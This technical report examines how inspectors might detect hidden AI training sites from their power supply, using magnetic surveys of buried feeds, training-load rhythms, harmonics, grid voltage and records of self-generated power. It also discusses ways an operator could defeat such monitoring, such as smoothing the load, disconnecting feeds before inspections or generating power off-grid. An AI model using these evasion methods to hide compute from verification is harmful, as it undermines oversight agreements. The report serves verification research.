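Once the depth is known, the operator can calculate the current from the field strength, but has to know whether to use the formula for a net current or the one for a balanced load, because the two can give very different answers. If coils 0.4 meters apart measure 1 and 0.75 microtesla, the source could be a net current of 6 amperes at a depth of 1.2 meters. It could also be a balanced load of about 270 amperes in a trefoil cable 2.6 meters down, which at 132 kilovolts is more than 60 megawatts. A third reading 10 meters to the side would distinguish them, because the net current would produce 0.12 microtesla there and the balanced load 0.06, provided that nothing else nearby produced a similar field.

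A search can also miss a balanced cable entirely. Radiodetection's *Electrical Power Frequencies*, a locator maker's guide, warns that a passive search may easily find a low-voltage cable and miss an 11-kilovolt one close by, because loads on high-voltage cables are usually better balanced. It adds that pipes and the steel bars in concrete can also carry power-frequency signals, so a passive search can detect a conductor but not identify it.

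Depth is another limit. FHWA puts the working depth at about 3 meters in ideal soil, apparently for a crew using its own transmitter, and considerably less in dry sand or iron-rich soil. That is enough to find a cable in an ordinary trench but not one in a deep tunnel. A sensitive magnetometer tuned to 50 or 60 hertz can detect cables at much greater depths.

A passive locator can miss a cable that is live but carries no load. Such a cable still draws a small charging current, roughly 5 amperes per kilometer at 132 kilovolts, assuming a typical capacitance of 0.2 microfarads per kilometer. The current shrinks toward the far end of the cable. One kilometer from that end, it would produce about 30 nanotesla at a distance of 2 meters, which a good magnetometer could easily detect in a magnetically quiet place. An idle feed is therefore hard to find from the air but not necessarily from the ground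 directly above it, unless the operator has disconnected it at the substation.

### Measuring the load from above ground

Grid companies also want to measure a buried cable's load without digging, so they can catch people stealing electricity. *On Cable Selection and Load Detection* (Bartling, Cramer and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for the Dutch grid company Alliander. Detecting a thief's cable is much the same problem as detecting a hidden site's feed, although the thief's cable carries far less power.

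Bartling and colleagues calculate that a balanced cable with 250 amperes in each phase produces a field of about 1.6 microtesla one meter away, which is easy to measure. Alliander's crews already have a locator with twelve magnetometers in two groups at different heights. It can estimate the current at the frequency of a crew's transmitter, but it cannot display the load at 50 hertz. Bartling and colleagues think this is because every other cable on the network produces a field at that frequency.

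They then took a diamond magnetometer to one of Alliander's sites. A low-voltage cable about 60 centimeters down supplied a container with 19 lamps, which they could switch on and off to change the load. At the first position, most of the field came from the container's wall, probably from electronics connected to the lamps. At the second, they measured about 2 microtesla, four or five times what a balanced load should have produced. When they cut the total current from about 71 amperes to 2, the field didn't change. It also didn't weaken with height the way either formula predicts.

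A commercial field meter agreed with the diamond sensor, so the sensor was probably not at fault. Bartling and colleagues suspect unbalanced current but call the constant reading surprising. A steady net current of 6 amperes would explain the strength of the reading. They think a net current that large is unlikely, yet the published British figures for an 11-kilovolt cable imply 5.6 amperes. If the current came from other customers on the same network, switching off the lamps would not have affected it.

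This was one cable on one site, and a dedicated high-voltage feed should have fewer stray currents. But the team knew roughly where the cable ran, controlled its load and stood almost on top of it, and still could not tell from the field whether the lamps were on. Inspectors should not expect to read a site's power consumption from a magnetometer on the ground. Bartling and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the analysis, which a more sensitive instrument would not fix. They suggest measuring the field and its gradient at many points at once. An earlier experiment from the University of Southampton, *Detection and location of underground cables using magnetic field measurements*, fitted a model to readings from an array of coils and got useful results, but only in uncluttered places.

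### Transformers and motors as magnetic dipoles

The equipment inside the site has magnetic fields too. A current flowing around a loop has a magnetic moment equal to the current times the area of the loop, in ampere-square meters (A·m²). To the side of the loop, at a distance much greater than its size, the field in tesla is

B = 10⁻⁷ × moment ÷ r³

and along the loop's axis it is twice that. A moment of 1 A·m² therefore produces 10⁻¹⁶ tesla, or 0.0001 picotesla, at 1 kilometer. Happer and colleagues use this as their reference value for detecting underground machinery. They expect the dipole part of a machine's field to dominate at such distances, because the more complicated parts fall with the fourth power of distance or faster.

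They also say that commercial induction coils could detect a field as weak as 10⁻¹⁶ tesla in about 100 seconds. That looks optimistic at grid frequency. At 50 hertz, the one-meter coil in the earlier calculation would still have 0.002 picotesla of noise after 100 seconds, twenty times the field they say is detectable. Its noise would fall to that level only near 1,000 hertz, the top of the range they considered. Natural noise is a bigger problem. If it is 0.3 picotesla per root hertz, a machine 1 kilometer away would need a moment of about 1,500 A·m² to stand out clearly after 100 seconds.

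Happer and colleagues did not know whether real machines are that strong. They call source strength one of the central unknowns and recommend measuring ordinary commercial machinery early on. An inspector could do this with a tape measure and a field meter. For example, if the field 5 meters from the center of a transformer is 1 microtesla, the transformer's magnetic moment is about 1,250 A·m².

The layout of the conductors allows a rough estimate. A transformer's iron core and steel tank contain most of the field from its windings, so the exposed connections probably matter more. The estimates below multiply the earlier formula for flat conductors by the length of the exposed run, using assumed spacings and lengths.

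| Equipment | Current and layout | Estimated moment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 MVA transformer, 480-volt side | 3,600 A, conductors 0.15 m apart for 1 m | 900 A·m² |
| 50 MW transformer, 33 kV side | 875 A, conductors 0.5 m apart for 2 m | 1,500 A·m² |
| Open-air substation at 132 kV | 219 A, conductors 3 m apart for 50 m | 57,000 A·m² |

The open-air substation carries the smallest current but has by far the largest moment, because its conductors are long and far apart. An underground substation would probably use compact, metal-enclosed equipment with a much smaller moment.

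The next table compares these sources with the trefoil feed. The first range assumes natural noise of 0.3 picotesla per root hertz and ten seconds of measurement. The others are the distances within which the source's field is stronger than the nearest transmission line's, for the two locations used earlier. A 50-megawatt site would need at least 17 of the smaller transformers, and their row assumes that all their fields add up perfectly, which is unlikely.

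| Source | Field at 1 km | Natural noise only | Line 20 km away | Line 1 km away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 3 MVA transformer | 0.09 pT | 600 m | 300 m | 40 m |
| Seventeen of them in step | 1.6 pT | 1.5 km | 780 m | 100 m |
| Open-air substation | 5.7 pT | 2.3 km | 1.2 km | 160 m |
| Feed, balanced currents | 5 pT | 3.4 km | 1.3 km | 60 m |
| Feed, 1 A of net current | 200 pT | 20 km | 5 km | 150 m |

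In quiet surroundings, the feed has a longer detection range than any of the equipment. Close to a transmission line, the substation and the 17 transformers have longer ranges than the feed's balanced currents, but the substation would be visible in photographs. The transformers would be deep underground, and a range of 100 meters is no use if the cavern is 100 meters down. The feed usually lies about a meter below the surface, and a searcher can cross it anywhere along its length.

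Happer and colleagues propose using the rotation of the magnetic field to distinguish machines from natural noise. The field of a three-phase machine tends to rotate as the phases peak in turn, and they suspect that lightning and the upper atmosphere cannot easily produce a rotating field. They knew of no data on this. Even if they are right, the test would not distinguish a machine from the grid, because the field from balanced currents in any trefoil cable also rotates.

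### Experiments at the Oak Ridge reactor

The best field data on magnetic monitoring of a large facility come from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Under a US government project called MINOS, researchers surrounded the High Flux Isotope Reactor with sensors to test whether they could follow its operation from outside. The reactor produces 85 megawatts of heat, somewhat more than a 50-megawatt cluster would. The heat comes from nuclear fuel, so the electrical equipment that reveals the reactor's operation is mainly the cooling system's pumps and fans, which a compute site would also need.

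Tibbetts, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Classification of Nuclear Reactor Operations Using Spatial Importance and Multisensor Networks*, used twelve boxes of simple sensors, each of which recorded magnetic field, vibration, temperature and other quantities for about 40 weeks. A statistical model using data from all twelve boxes was 58 percent accurate at determining whether the reactor was on, hardly better than the roughly 55 percent from always answering "off". With only the three most useful boxes, accuracy rose to 84 percent. A neural network improved from 81 to 88 percent when given data from seven boxes.

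The boxes near the cooling tower helped most. In a test with only one of these boxes, the variation in the magnetic field was the most informative measurement. Boxes near the offices and the main entrance made the first model worse, probably because of passing people and vehicles. More sensors did not mean better results, and a sensor that failed partway through seems to have caused errors in the neural network's predictions. *Predicting the Power Level of a Nuclear Reactor by Combining Multiple Modalities* reports that outages were a general problem over about a year of monitoring at the site.

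*Application of Machine Learning for Classification of Nuclear Reactor Operational Status* (2023) describes a simpler test with one magnetometer next to the cooling fans. The researchers trained two models on three of the reactor's operating cycles and tested them on another, one minute of data at a time. The better model had a balanced accuracy of 95.7 percent, which is the average of its success rates for "on" and "off". The published error counts imply that it misclassified about 5 percent of the minutes when the reactor was off and about 3.6 percent of the minutes when it was on. The errors seemed randomly scattered, so a majority vote over a longer period should remove most of them.

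The sensor took only 16 readings a second, too few to record a 60-hertz field properly. Unless the electronics filtered it out, the grid signal would have appeared as a false 4-hertz signal. The models may have relied on that or on slower changes, so the result does not show how well an instrument designed for grid frequency would work. The paper also gives no distance in meters, and a sensor beside the fans is well inside most fences. Even at this reactor, magnetic sensors were not clearly the best choice. Earlier work cited in the paper detected the fans' low-frequency sound from about 900 meters away. According to the Seismological Society of America's *Nuclear Reactor Power Levels Can Be Monitored Using Seismic, Acoustic Data* (2022), vibration and sound sensors 50 meters from the same reactor could tell whether it was on or off with 98 percent accuracy.

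Estimating the reactor's power level was harder. In *Reactor Power Level Estimation by Fusing Multi-Modal Sensor Measurements*, Rao, Greulich and colleagues (2020) clamped current sensors around power lines to the facility and worked out how hard two of the four cooling fans were running. Estimates of reactor power from these data alone had a typical error of 16.5 percent. Estimates from thermal cameras, which measured the temperature difference between the cooling pipes, had an error of 5.1 percent, and combining all the sensors reduced the error to 3.5 percent. The electrical data came from clamps on the wires, so they don't show that anyone could make the same estimate from a distance.

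All of these models learned from records of when the reactor was running, which inspectors at a hidden site would not have. In *Machine learning for reactor power monitoring with limited labeled data*, Stewart, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) used magnetic and vibration data from four reactors to test how models perform when such records are scarce. With 400 labeled samples for each power level, their best score was 0.74 at a large reactor and 0.62 at a small one, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding data from a similar reactor elsewhere did not help. A model trained at a declared data center might therefore be of little use at an undeclared one, though detecting that a feed carries current at all requires no training data.

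### Walking a loop around a suspected site

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements. Six include challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site at short notice, but only one includes geophysical sensing. A magnetic survey would fit easily into such a visit. The inspectors would walk a closed loop around the site, and any cable that enters from outside would have to pass beneath their path. A loop with a radius of 1 kilometer is 6.3 kilometers long and takes about two hours to walk at an easy pace.

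The inspectors would look for a peak in the field at each crossing. They could not measure the site's total current by adding up the field around the loop. Ampère's law holds for any surface bounded by the loop, including a dome of air above the site. No current flows through that dome, so the sum would be zero however much power the site drew.

The table gives the peak field for the 50-megawatt trefoil feed, measured 1 meter above the ground. The width is the distance over which the balanced field stays above half its peak.

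| Depth of cable | Balanced currents | 1 A of net current | Width of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1,300 nT | 100 nT | 4 m |
| 10 m | 44 nT | 18 nT | 22 m |
| 30 m | 5.6 nT | 6.5 nT | 62 m |
| 100 m | 0.5 nT | 2 nT | 200 m |

A cable in an ordinary trench would be obvious. If it were 100 meters deep, a transmission line 1 kilometer away could hide it, because the line's field can change by as much as 0.5 nanotesla over the width of the cable's peak. Fences, pipes and rails around the perimeter may also carry stray current from the grid. If these currents made peaks below 5 nanotesla unreliable, the inspectors could use the balanced field to rule out a 50-megawatt feed down to about 30 meters, and a 10-megawatt feed at the same voltage down to about 14 meters. A steel pipe around the cables would reduce both depths.

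Over the next day or two, the inspectors could dig at each shallow crossing and clamp a meter around the cables. A clamp around all three phases measures only the net current, so they would need to clamp each phase separately, which would require cutting open a three-core cable. If the phases run in separate cables, the clamp would also enclose each cable's metal sheath, which can carry enough current to distort the reading. The inspectors would also need the voltage to convert the current into power.

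Inspectors could visit the nearest substation to learn the voltage and find out which circuit feeds the site. To help crews pick the right cable in a trench, Bartling and colleagues suggest comparing the cable's changing field with live readings from a substation's meters until one circuit matches. This method would work equally well at a fence if the inspectors trusted the meters.

A loaded cable might only pass under the site on its way elsewhere, so finding one would not prove that the site uses the power. Such a cable crosses the loop twice, and the site's share is the difference between the currents measured at the two crossings. If the cable carried 100 megawatts and each measurement could be off by 10 percent, a 10-megawatt site could go unnoticed. The current also would not show whether the load was a compute cluster or a factory.

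Finding no cable would be stronger evidence, but only that the site has no live alternating-current feed within the depth limit. The site might still generate its own power, use direct current, or have disconnected its feed when the inspectors announced their visit.

If inspectors left sensors behind, an operator who disconnected the site to avoid detection would have to keep it shut down for as long as the sensors stayed. A ring of 63 sensors, one every 100 meters, would put every point where a feed could cross the ring within 50 meters of a sensor. At that distance, a shallow 50-megawatt feed produces about 2 nanotesla from its balanced currents and 4 from one ampere of net current. That is enough in open country but marginal near a transmission line. Once the inspectors had found the feed, a few sensors directly above it would monitor it better. Happer and colleagues suggest that sensors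 on overhead lines could draw power from the line's field and report by radio. The field above a buried cable is much weaker, so a ground sensor would probably need a battery or a solar panel.

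## Telling an AI cluster from other heavy loads

A sensor above a feed can record its current for weeks, but a heavy current could equally be feeding a factory. How the current changes over time is a better clue than its size. While a cluster trains a large model, its power draw rises and falls about once a second, which few other loads of that size do. But data centers increasingly smooth out this pattern to protect the grid, and a cluster that only answers users' requests may never produce it.

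### Thousands of chips in step

Training runs in short rounds called iterations. In each round, every chip processes its own share of the data and then exchanges results with the others, and none can start the next round until the exchange is finished. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports that a chip draws close to its maximum power while it computes and can drop close to its idle power while it communicates. Because all the chips do this together, the power swings on a large job can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. In readings from a large job on H100 servers, most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz.

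Measurements from the grid agree. Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, analyzed the current drawn by a 100 MW training site in the territory of Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility. The main fluctuation was slower than 1 hertz, with occasional bursts up to 7 hertz. The pattern changed abruptly every few days, which they attribute to changes in the cluster's setup. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites reports of grid disturbances that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 hertz. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) adds that the high-power part of each cycle may contain faster fluctuations of 5 to 30 hertz.

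Estimates of the size of the swing vary. The head of one power company told Bloomberg that half the load of a gigawatt site can come and go every few seconds (Malik, 2026, *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*). Simulations by Kimpson and colleagues assume a drop of about 30 percent in each cycle. In the 50-megawatt example, the servers draw about 31 megawatts and cooling takes the rest, so a 30 percent drop in the servers' draw is a swing of roughly 10 megawatts.

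This rhythm is a sign of training rather than of AI in general. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) says that inference, or answering users, does not create similar patterns. Kimpson and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as servers that process large stored batches of requests in step.

### The rhythm in the cable's magnetic field

If the load swings f times a second, the current in a 50-hertz feed is approximately

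I(t) = I₀ × [1 + m cos(2πft)] × cos(2π × 50t)

where m is the size of the swing above and below the average, as a fraction of the average. Multiplied out, this is a 50-hertz current plus two weaker ones at 50 − f and 50 + f hertz, called sidebands. Each has m/2 times the strength of the main current. A swing of 10 megawatts around an average of 50 makes m equal to 0.1, so a once-a-second rhythm produces sidebands at 49 and 51 hertz with 5 percent of the main field.

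For the trefoil feed at 132 kilovolts, each sideband would be about 65 nanotesla at 2 meters, 25 picotesla at 100 meters and 0.25 picotesla at 1 kilometer. The last figure is about three times the natural noise in a 16-second measurement. Measuring for longer helps less than it would with a steady signal, because the timing of the iterations drifts. The rhythm should be easy to record close to the cable. Kimpson and colleagues found that a meter needs only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, which a magnetometer can easily provide.

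Sidebands also avoid some of the clutter from other lines, whose fields are mostly at exactly 50 hertz. The transmission line in the earlier example produces 1,400 picotesla at 1 kilometer. If its load fluctuated near 1 hertz by only 0.1 percent, its sidebands would be 0.7 picotesla. The feed's sidebands would be stronger than that out to about 600 meters, whereas the feed's whole balanced field is stronger than the line's only out to 60 meters.

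If that transmission line supplies the hidden site, it also carries the 10-megawatt swing. A 400-kilovolt line with conductors 10 meters apart would then produce sidebands of about 12 picotesla at 1 kilometer, about fifty times stronger than the buried feed's. A searcher might therefore detect the swing on an overhead line first and follow it from substation to substation. In a real grid, the swing would divide among several lines and be weaker on each.

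The field of the net current reaches farthest. If that current does not vary with the load, as on the Dutch 150-kilovolt circuits, a distant sensor could detect the cable but not the load's rhythm.

### Harmonics from power supplies

Server power supplies also distort the current. The simplest kind draws current only when the grid voltage exceeds the voltage on its storage capacitor, which happens briefly near each peak. The resulting pulses consist of a 50-hertz current plus harmonics at 150, 250, 350 hertz and so on. Modern server supplies contain a circuit that makes the current follow the voltage more closely, which typically reduces the harmonics to a few percent of the 50-hertz current at full load.

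Many factories and backup power systems use large three-phase rectifiers, whose main harmonics are the fifth, seventh, eleventh and thirteenth. In the most basic design, the fifth is about 20 percent of the current at the mains frequency and the seventh about 14 percent. Engineers reduce these harmonics with filters or by combining rectifiers whose harmonics cancel.

A fifth harmonic of 5 percent on the 50-megawatt feed would produce 0.25 picotesla at 1 kilometer, the same as one of the sidebands. It would be much weaker evidence of an AI cluster, because phone chargers, LED lamps and factory motors with electronic controls produce the same frequencies.

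### Household sensors near US data centers

The best-known attempt to link harmonics to data centers is an analysis Bloomberg published in December 2024. It used readings from Whisker Labs' Ting sensors, which plug into ordinary sockets in homes. The sensors measure total harmonic distortion, the combined strength of the harmonics as a percentage of the main voltage. A common engineering limit for household supplies is 8 percent.

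Data Center Dynamics' *AI data centers causing distortions in US power grid* reports that more than three-quarters of the highly distorted readings came from within 50 miles of large data center activity. All About Industries' *AI data centers strain the quality of the power grid* puts the number of sensors at about 770,000 and reports that more than half of the worst-affected homes were within 20 miles of such activity.

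According to heise online's *AI energy hunger*, utilities questioned the analysis and said their own measurements met industry standards. A Dominion spokesman, quoted in *AI needs so much power it's making yours worse*, said most new data centers in Virginia must have their own substation and transformer, which isolates them from nearby distribution circuits.

A circle with a radius of 50 miles covers about 20,000 square kilometers, and developers often build data centers near large cities, where many of the homes are. If three-quarters of all the sensors were also within 50 miles, the headline figure would not be evidence that data centers cause the distortion. The affected areas also don't closely match the largest data center markets. Energy Connects' *Chicago Is Worst Area in the US for ‘Distorted’ Power Supplies* also lists Denver and Boulder, although neither is one of the country's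 largest markets. Chicago ranked worst even though Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers.

Further results from Chicago have not settled the cause. CleanTechnica reports that more than a third of the area's sensors had high average readings over nine months. Whisker Labs later said that 40 percent of homes in a surveyed part of the area served by ComEd, the local utility, had distorted power. ComEd replied that the measures were unsubstantiated and not standard in the industry (Energy Central's *Illinois ComEd customers may be paying for electrical waste, company says*). Old equipment, rooftop solar panels and household electronics could all contribute.

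The study compared readings from homes with the locations of data centers Bloomberg already knew about. Even if data centers do cause much of the distortion, someone using the same readings to look for an unknown site would have to search thousands of square kilometers.

### A magnetic sensor beside one GPU

At very short range, a magnetic sensor can reveal what a chip is doing. *MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to detect when hackers secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's graphics cards (GPUs). The researchers attached a fluxgate sensor costing about $3 to the side of a desktop computer and tested 14 models of card. About one second of data was enough to detect 98.6 percent of mining on average, with false alarms on fewer than 0.7 percent of other recordings.

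The sensor measured the field from the wires that power the card. A mining program sends the card calculations in batches, and each batch produces a small pulse of current. On one card, these pulses made a clear peak at about 1,500 hertz that did not appear when the card trained a neural network, rendered graphics or decoded video. The peak disappeared when the researchers removed either the computing part or the memory-reading part of the mining program.

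Xiao and colleagues compared cryptocurrency mining with 80 other tasks, 13 of them neural-network training. The security consultant Jay Abbott said in Communications of the ACM that he wanted to see the false-alarm rate for similar work, such as cracking passwords or rendering. The 80 tasks included cryptography and graphics, which partly answers him. But the software only separates mining from everything else, so it could not pick out neural-network training from the other tasks. The researchers also got their main results on graphics cards of the same models they had used to train the software.

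Detection was still above 98 percent at 28 centimeters from a plastic side panel and above 91 percent at 24 centimeters from a metal one. The method would not work on the cable that supplies a whole site, partly because of distance and partly because a server's power supply stores enough energy to smooth out pulses a thousandth of a second apart. Little of the 1,500-hertz pattern would therefore reach the grid side.

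The pulses from different cards are also not synchronized. When 31,000 cards pulse independently, their combined pulses are only about 180 times as large as one card's, because they grow with the square root of the number of cards, while the total current is 31,000 times as large. Training has neither problem, because its swings are slow enough to pass through the power supplies and its chips are synchronized.

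### Smelters, mines, pumping stations and cryptocurrency sites

The table compares the likely patterns of several heavy loads. The entries for training and arc furnaces draw on grid measurements, and most of the others are inferred from how the equipment works.

| Load | Over seconds | Over hours and days |
|---|---|---|
| AI training | Regular swing near 1 Hz | Mostly flat, rhythm changes every few days |
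| AI inference | Irregular | Mostly flat or follows demand |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Very steady | Flat, may stop when power is expensive |
| Aluminum smelter | Very steady | Flat for months |
| Electric arc furnace | Strong, irregular fluctuation | Repeated batches |
| Mine | Hoists start and stop every minute or two | Flat, or follows shifts |
| Pumping station | Steady | Steps as pumps start and stop |

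The training rhythm, if present, distinguishes a cluster from a smelter or a pumping station, but not from every factory, because presses, welding lines and piston compressors can also repeat their cycles about once a second. A long recording would help, since a machine tends to keep the same cycle for months, while the rhythm of the Dominion site changed every few days. Kimpson and colleagues add that equipment inside a data center can produce a rhythm that looks like training. On a single Nvidia A100 chip, the power-management system produced its own oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz.

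Without the rhythm, a cryptocurrency mine is probably the hardest load to distinguish from an AI cluster. Both have thousands of electronic power supplies, need heavy cooling, and run day and night. Mining machines work independently, so their small fluctuations average out. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) reports that a program imitating a miner on one GPU drew 87 watts, varying by only 0.5 percent. This is weak evidence about real mines because the program drew only a quarter of the power of the training test.

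A load's daily pattern is less specific to AI clusters than its rhythm. Ghosh, Luthra and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Conforming Load Pattern Analysis*, grouped 46 of Dominion's transformers by their hourly loads on two summer days. The group that apparently served homes and businesses varied more than five times as much over a day as the flattest group, which they think supplied very large data centers. They could not confirm this because Dominion cannot observe loads beyond its own transformers. A flat load therefore suggests a data center rather than a suburb, but smelters also have flat loads.

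Temperature might provide another clue. In summer the data center loads rose and fell with the weather, because hot days require more cooling. A smelter's load should depend much less on the weather. But the load of an AI cluster in a cavern cooled by a deep lake might not follow the air temperature either.

### Transformers, batteries and power smoothing

Transformers barely weaken the training rhythm, because its sidebands are so close to 50 hertz that they pass through almost as easily as the main current. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* says that, without smoothing, the same pattern appears in the racks, across the data center and at its connection to the utility. Transformers weaken harmonics more, since they trap most of the third harmonic and can be arranged so that some of the others cancel.

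An ordinary battery backup system normally keeps its battery charged and passes changes in the load on to the grid. It can also add fluctuations of its own. Mishra and colleagues describe an unstable backup system that caused oscillations above 14 hertz for more than two hours at a data center that was not an AI training site.

Equipment designed to smooth the load is much more effective. Choukse and colleagues compare three methods. First, software can give idle chips extra calculations. This wastes energy, and in their system it slowed the main job by less than 5 percent. Second, Nvidia's GB200 chips can hold their power above a set minimum. In a simulation based on a real training job, setting the minimum at 90 percent of rated power increased energy use by 10.5 percent. Third, energy storage in the racks can charge while the chips communicate and discharge while they compute.

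The second method would leave a swing of roughly 2 megawatts at the 50-megawatt site, if the chips account for a little over half the servers' power. The sidebands at 1 kilometer would fall from 0.25 to about 0.05 picotesla. Storage could remove even more of the swing, since smoothing a 10-megawatt swing at 1 hertz takes less than 2 megajoules of storage, or about 50 joules per chip.

Slower changes are harder to hide. If the cluster's power fell by 20 megawatts for half a minute while it saved its work, the storage would have to absorb 600 megajoules, several hundred times as much. Choukse and colleagues say that storage large enough for starting and stopping a job would be very expensive. These step changes in power may therefore remain on the feed after storage has smoothed out the regular rhythm, but pumping stations and factories produce them too.

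Smoothing will probably become more common at legal sites, so finding it would not be suspicious. Malik reports that builders in a hurry have often installed too little of it and that the strain has worn out some batteries within weeks. In 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, issued a rare high-level alert requiring large data centers to address the risks. A hidden site has the same practical reason to smooth its load, especially if its operator wants to avoid the utility's attention. The operator could also disguise the timing of training, but would lose some computing capacity by doing so.

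### The shared grid voltage and the cable's own field

A searcher can look for the rhythm of a training cluster's load in the magnetic field near the feed or in the voltage of the grid that supplies it. When a load increases, the voltage falls slightly for everyone connected nearby. NVIDIA says that sudden changes in a training cluster's load can cause voltage spikes or sags for other grid customers. A sensor in an ordinary socket could therefore detect the rhythm without anyone going near the site.

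A 50-megawatt site would have a small effect on grid voltage. Suppose it connects to a strong substation that could deliver 5,000 megavolt-amperes into a short circuit, and the network's resistance is a tenth of its reactance (its opposition to changes in current). A 10-megawatt swing in the site's load would then change the voltage by about 0.02 percent, or roughly 50 millivolts at a 230-volt socket. A sensitive recorder could measure that, but kettles, elevators and factories cause larger changes. The effect would be larger on a weak rural grid, so a remote site there would be easier to detect.

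Voltage measurements also mix the effects of many customers. In the record from the data center with the faulty backup system, Mishra and colleagues found about 17 minutes of activity across a wide range of frequencies, which they attribute to a nearby arc furnace. A voltage sensor near a hidden cluster would also pick up the effects of neighboring loads, and one sensor could not show which cable the rhythm came from. Several sensors could narrow the area, because the voltage change should be largest near the source.

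The cable's own field is harder to reach but much more specific. A searcher could record the voltage at a socket and the field above a suspected feed at the same time. If the cable supplied the cluster, its current would swing by about 10 percent above and below the average while the voltage hardly changed. The current in an ordinary neighbor's cable would change only about as much as the voltage. This comparison would link the rhythm to one cable without the utility's help, though nobody appears to have tested it on a buried feed.

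Grid faults offer another clue that smoothing does not remove. When the voltage dips, many data centers switch to backup power to protect their equipment. In 2026, data centers on PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, shed 3 gigawatts of load within seconds (Savalia, 2026, *3 GW Off PJM, Again*). A sensor above a hidden feed might record a similar sudden loss of current after a nearby lightning strike. Some factories also trip off when the voltage dips, so the searcher would need to record several such events and could not choose when they happened.

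## Sites that generate their own power

A search for power feeds will miss a site that generates its own power and has no feed. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce electricity in the low hundreds of megawatts. That is enough for the 130 MW that 100,000 H100s draw, so a state might secretly generate all the power it needs. Koopmanschap and Barten consider evading power monitoring "relatively straightforward at any scale" for the same reason. They add that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generation may make off-grid power look normal. Teague and colleagues assume off-grid power when they describe the underground site, in a mine or an excavated cavity, that a cheat might prefer to the seabed.

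None of these papers estimates how easy the generator would be to find, though Scher and Thiergart suggest watching for off-grid generation as well as loads on the grid.

### Gas turbines near Memphis

The best evidence on large self-powered sites comes from the data centers of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI. In 2024 it began turning an old factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data center called Colossus 1. The substation next door could supply only 8 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so the company brought in gas turbines. For a second data center, Colossus 2, it set up a larger group of turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

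The table draws on Congressman Frank Pallone's 2026 letter to Musk, an estimate by the Southern Environmental Law Center in the Memphis Flyer, drone pictures in Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, and Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*.

| Date | Site | Turbines | Capacity | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Colossus 1 | 16 | 105 MW | Environmental groups |
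| March 2025 | Colossus 1 | 35 | 421 MW | Photographs from a plane |
| January 2026 | Southaven | 27 | Not given | Drone and public records |
| June 2026 | Southaven | 60 | 1,445 MW | Court filing |
| July 2026 | Southaven | 69 | about 1,775 MW | State regulators |

Outsiders often learned more than official accounts disclosed. Local officials said only 15 turbines were running at Colossus 1, but the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) had thermal images showing nearly all 35 in use. Gas Outlook reported that 33 were giving off heat. At Southaven, Floodlight's thermal camera showed 15 of the 27 turbines running. Regulators' emails later revealed 59 turbines there, twice as many as the company had admitted (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*).

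All these observers already knew where to look, so their success is evidence that observers can confirm a known site, but not that they can find an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists warns in its report that satellite images are poorly suited to finding a data center from scratch. The turbines also stood in the open. Still, they were hard to ignore from the ground. Gaffney describes metal stacks above the fence, shimmering exhaust, and a constant drone in nearby homes despite a $7 million sound wall.

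The Southaven site covers 114 acres. If all 69 turbines fit on it, a 50 MW plant built at the same density would need about 3 acres. Two turbines of the average size there would supply 50 MW, without spares. A 50 MW plant could therefore be much less conspicuous than the Memphis plant, which is 35 times larger.

Both data centers later connected to the grid. By 2025 Colossus 1 was receiving 150 MW from a new substation, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*. SpaceXAI has agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines from Southaven by 2027, according to Nguyen's *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (2026). Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reports that Colossus 2 now draws power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal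 utility.

Musk puts the new connection at almost 1 gigawatt and 500 kilovolts, though the utility has given no figure for the power (Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026)). A gigawatt at that voltage takes about 1,150 amperes per phase. An overhead line carrying that current, with conductors 10 meters apart, would produce a magnetic field of about 4 nanotesla at 1 kilometer, about 800 times the balanced field of the buried 50-megawatt feed. But a company in a hurry uses turbines until the grid is ready, and a government hiding a cluster would not have the same reason to switch to the grid.

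### Other data centers with their own power

Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* counts 59 US data centers that plan to generate their own power, with about 90 gigawatts of capacity between them. By mid-2026 only about 2 gigawatts were operating, at four projects. Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together had 1,498 MW, a data center in Abilene, Texas, had 360 MW from ten turbines, and one in Sterling, Virginia, had 132 MW. Worldwide, BloombergNEF found 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power operating and about 114 planned (Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026)).

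These numbers support Koopmanschap and Barten's worry that self-generation will become ordinary, but it is not ordinary yet. Today, an inspector who found a large undeclared data center with its own turbines would have only a handful of legal ones to compare it with.

Thomas found the projects through permits, company filings and press releases, and used satellite pictures to check their progress. A secret site would produce none of this paperwork. Generator purchases might still reveal it, since analysts already follow the market closely. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) tracks 75 gigawatts of firm orders.

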